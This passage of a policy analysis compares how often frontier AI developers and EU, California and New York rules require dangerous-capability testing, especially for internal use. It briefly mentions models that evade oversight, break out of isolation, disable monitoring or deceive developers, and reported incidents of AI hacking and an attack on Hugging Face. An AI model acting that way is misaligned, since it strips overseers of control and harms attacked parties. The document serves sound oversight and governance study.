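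OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Anthropic's first policy, also from 2023, called for tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or three months. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

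The compute triggers would require tests more often if progress were faster. Anthropic's current policy gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year.

| First trigger | Months between tests at 9-fold yearly growth | At 81-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2 times | 3.8 | 1.9 |
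| Anthropic, 4 times | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Google DeepMind, 6 times | 9.8 | 4.9 |

In both cases, the three-month rules would have required a test before Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's compute trigger did. Anthropic later lengthened its calendar limit to six months. Under that limit, the calendar would require a test first at ninefold growth, but the compute trigger would do so at 81-fold growth, so tests would come sooner if progress sped up. None of the three companies' current policies includes a compute multiple that triggers testing.

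### Anthropic: from a testing schedule to a reporting schedule

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set out two stages of testing. Staff first checked whether a new or existing model was "notably more capable" than the last one they had tested thoroughly. Either of two conditions was enough:

1. On automated tests in risky fields, the model had improved by "4x or more in Effective Compute".
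2. "Six months’ worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated."

The second condition used calendar time because Anthropic had no good way to measure the effect of better prompts and tools. It required retesting even if a model's weights had not changed. If a model met either condition, staff had to test it thoroughly, without the safety training that might hide an ability and with the resources a realistic attacker would have. The testing and resulting decision "should ideally be concluded within about a month". An existing model could therefore go about seven months between one thorough assessment and the result of the next.

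Hacking was an exception. Anthropic listed it as an ability that needed investigation but had no set threshold, and promised to test for it either before or after deployment. Under this policy, Anthropic could therefore discover a model's hacking ability only after deploying it, and hacking was the ability that stood out in Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's website still listed version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, as the current version on 2 December. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company must do the following:

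- Publish a Risk Report "every 3-6 months", covering the situation on a date no more than 30 days before publication.
- Include every public model in that report, along with any internal model that it has found to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did.
- Publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed.
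- Publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of those two kinds.

The policy sets no interval for tests. A Risk Report must include test results for each model it covers, so the tests must happen before the report is published, but staff may have been using the model for months by then.

If staff start using a new model the day after a report's coverage date, the next scheduled report may be about seven months away. The 30-day rule can shorten that wait, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic decides that the model is significantly riskier, and the policy sets no deadline for that decision. The rule also leaves out some important abilities. For example, a jump in hacking skill triggers it only if Anthropic concludes that the jump raises the risk from misalignment or automated research.

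Still, outsiders have learned things under the new policy that they might not otherwise have. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the August report disclosed two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5, and staff were already using the stronger one heavily. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on how the company reviews models before internal deployment. This practice began with the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview and goes further than the company's written policy.

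Anthropic rewrote its policy mainly because the old one committed the company to safeguards whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if one developer pauses and others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. That may justify a weaker promise to pause, but it does not explain why the company should promise less about when it will test, since testing is much less of a burden than pausing and gives competitors little advantage.

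*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, predicted that some people would be upset by the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast", and pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account. GovAI also fears that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company will not keep.

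### Google: a test before outsiders get the model

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, requires the company's main test, a critical capability assessment, "prior to the first external deployment" of a new frontier model. Google may skip the assessment for a small private release, for example to trusted testers, if an internal governance body accepts the risk.

Later versions of the same model go through a lighter process:

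1. When a round of post-training ends, staff check one or more checkpoints for a material change in capability. They consider the model's size, its origin and its scores on general benchmarks, and may add short versions of the tests for dangerous abilities.
2. They decide whether any improvement could undermine Google's earlier reasons for accepting the risk. If it could, the model needs another full assessment.

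The first step will not work well if the general benchmarks are saturated.

Google also sets alert thresholds a little below the capability levels it considers critical. These are meant to warn staff if a model might reach a critical level "before a critical capability assessment is conducted again". The right size for this safety buffer depends on the longest time between assessments, which Google does not specify. If progress makes the buffer too small, Google may test more often or change the thresholds. It may also change a threshold after a model has crossed it, if experts judge that the model is still far from the critical level. That is sensible when a test turns out to be too easy, but an outsider would have trouble telling whether Google made the change for that reason or for convenience.

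Version 3.1 introduced tracked capability levels, which sit below the critical levels and concern significant but not severe harm. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Another covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out their "significantly undermining human control". Once a model reaches this second level, Google assesses the risk periodically, and staff must get approval before using the model for high-risk internal work, such as automating AI research or building security systems.

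However, this protection applies only once Google knows that a model has reached the level, and the only full assessment with a fixed deadline comes before external release. The framework provides for earlier tests "as appropriate", and Google may well run them in time, but Google does not commit to doing so. At the invented company, a test in week 27 would satisfy a rule that requires testing before the public release in week 28, although staff would by then have been using the model for nine weeks.

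To prevent misuse by people, Google requires deployment safeguards only when outsiders get access. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to prevent misuse by its own staff. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, describes the new version of the framework as an improvement, especially because of its tracked levels, but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

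### OpenAI: from releases towards training

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its draft *Preparedness Framework* with version 2. The company tests models during development and before deployment, and the framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold existing safeguards do not cover. These deployments can include an important agent that only staff use, if the agent is a substantial advance.

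OpenAI explained that it releases new versions more often because reasoning models can gain abilities with less training than before. It therefore planned to rely on automated tests that could keep up with the releases, along with "periodic deeper dives" to check that those tests still worked. This plan makes sense, but OpenAI's framework does not specify how often the deeper dives should happen.

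OpenAI uses two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High in hacking, the company must have safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use and safeguards against misuse before external release. OpenAI reasons that a model able to break out of isolation or disable monitoring could prevent the company from tracking every other risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

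In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a then-unreleased model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly because of this evidence and partly because of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools, including ordinary internal use.

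This kind of monitoring can catch a failure between scheduled tests. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covers. It cannot replace capability tests, though, because a model may have an ability for months before any task leads the model to use it.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists separate measures for research, internal deployment and external deployment. If OpenAI turns these ideas into rules, it will need its safety evidence during training instead of by release. In September, the company was still writing the framework for this and described full safety cases as an aspiration.

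### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

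The Act gives little detail about when to test. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives more. It is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. In the meantime, they run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, which may depend on time, training compute, the stage of development or who has access.

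After release, signatories must send the Commission an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They must also report serious incidents, with deadlines that run from the day they become aware of the model's involvement:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

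Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The rules are least clear about internal use. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development, so a developer's trigger points can fall well before release. But the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A company could argue that this exemption covers a model used only by its own staff, and a regulator could reply that using a model for months of everyday work is no longer research.

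### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a report, including a summary of their risk assessments, by the time they release a new or substantially modified model.

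SB 53 deals with internal use more directly than the EU's Code does. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from internal use, and how it reviews the evidence before deciding to use a model extensively internally. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes.

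None of these rules sets a date for testing. Each company chooses its own timing, writes it into its framework, and is then legally required to follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A vague framework is easier to follow than a precise one, so companies have a reason to leave numbers out. But a company that includes a number can no longer ignore it without legal risk.

The company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident could soon kill or badly hurt someone, the company has only 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would probably not meet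 this definition.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach, but it gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates a state office to oversee them.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code (OpenAI, 2026). The company kept its Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks, so its own policy still strongly influences when it tests.

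A 15-day or 72-hour reporting deadline starts only when someone discovers the incident, so it does not speed up discovery. Claude's break-in of January 2026 went unnoticed for about seven months, and neither deadline would have started during that time. In the Hugging Face case, a deadline that ran from awareness of the model's role would have started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, nine days after the attack began.

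### The current rules compared

| Rule | What triggers an assessment | Internal use | Longest gap allowed | Duty after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No trigger for tests; reports follow a schedule | Covers models with significantly greater misalignment or automated-research risk | Six months between reports | Include all public models in each report |
| Google, version 3.1 | First external release, then any material change | Requires approval for high-risk uses at certain levels of ability | None stated | Monitor use and reassess after a material change |
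| OpenAI, version 2 | Deployments that might reach a threshold | Covers some important agents and large-scale use | None stated | Reassess after significant changes |
| EU Code of Practice | Market release and the developer's own trigger points | Covers development, but the Act exempts research | Six months between reports on the most capable models, with exceptions | Report serious incidents in 2 to 15 days |
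| California, SB 53 | The developer's own framework; a report at release | Covered, with summaries sent to the state | Three months between summaries, or another reasonable schedule | Report critical incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California | Similar to California | Report safety incidents in 72 hours |

Every maximum gap in the table is the time between reports, and none of these rules limits how long a developer may go without testing a model for dangerous abilities.

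Several of the rules depend on external release, so they could matter less if companies keep their best models to themselves. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. Staff might still use a new model during such a pause, and a rule that requires tests only before release could then leave it untested until the pause ends.

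### How long testing takes

A fixed testing interval is practical only if a company can finish good tests within it. In the October 2024 entry of its public record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reports that its most recent tests under the original three-month rule had finished three days late. Some had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as step-by-step prompting or choosing the best of several answers. In the policy's list of changes, the company says the rule had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over better methods and more thorough testing.

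The three days hardly mattered. If task length doubles every 131 days, it grows by less than 2% in three days. The missing techniques could have mattered far more, since step-by-step prompting tripled PaLM's score on grade-school mathematics. Anthropic considered the risk of a substantial underestimate low, but its experience supports the claim that a hurried test can be worse than a slightly late one.

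Anthropic later allowed a month for testing and a decision, which would take up a third of a three-month interval but only a sixth of a six-month one.

A company can get a provisional answer about a model's abilities weeks before a firm one. After a few days of evaluations, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. On 1 September, 25 days later, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. OpenAI did not wait for the firm answer before adding safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar rule, under which the company would treat a model as dangerous if it could not show otherwise. Such a rule makes slow testing less harmful because the company acts while it is still uncertain.

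External review takes additional time. Under its current policy, Anthropic asks external reviewers to comment on a Risk Report within 30 days. The policy requires an external review either when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and its public version omits information that matters for judging the risk, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one.

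### Fixed dates or judgement

Anthropic's trouble with the three-month rule is the best argument for leaving timing to a company's judgement. New abilities do not appear on a schedule, and a company may learn more by testing a big new model at once than by retesting an old one because a deadline has passed. Methods also change quickly, and a precise number can make a guess look scientific. Anthropic dropped a rule that its tests should leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute because nobody could yet estimate the right size with confidence.

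But these arguments are about how long an interval should be and what a test should contain. Anthropic responded to the problem in 2024 by lengthening the interval from three months to six, which kept a limit that others could check. The later removal of the limit needs a different justification, and competition between developers is a weak one.

A fixed date also makes it clear when a company has missed a deadline. Anthropic could report that it was three days late only because its policy set a date. Its current policy provides for an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its own procedures. A reviewer can easily check whether a report appeared within six months, but it is much harder to check whether Anthropic should have recognised sooner that an internal model was "significantly" riskier. The people who make that judgment also have commercial reasons to keep working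 with the model.

A scheduled date is also the only one of these triggers that works when nobody has noticed an improvement. Google's check for material change and Anthropic's 30-day rule both depend on someone noticing one, so neither leads to a closer look if a saturated benchmark or weak elicitation hides it. A scheduled test gives testers another chance to find the ability, provided they update their methods and don't just repeat the old test.

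A company can use judgement to decide when to test early and a fixed time limit to avoid waiting too long. Anthropic's 2025 policy combined the two, since its Responsible Scaling Officer could order a thorough assessment at any time. A six-month limit would have been feasible for Anthropic, judging by its own account of how long thorough tests take. But it would be too long for a model that goes into heavy internal use within days, so the rule should also require a test before that use begins.

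In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests another way to reduce reliance on a company's own judgement. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would place independent evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. Between reports, evaluators could see how staff use a new model, and they could object if a test came too late. How well this works will depend on whether they can publish their objections and whether the company can send them away.
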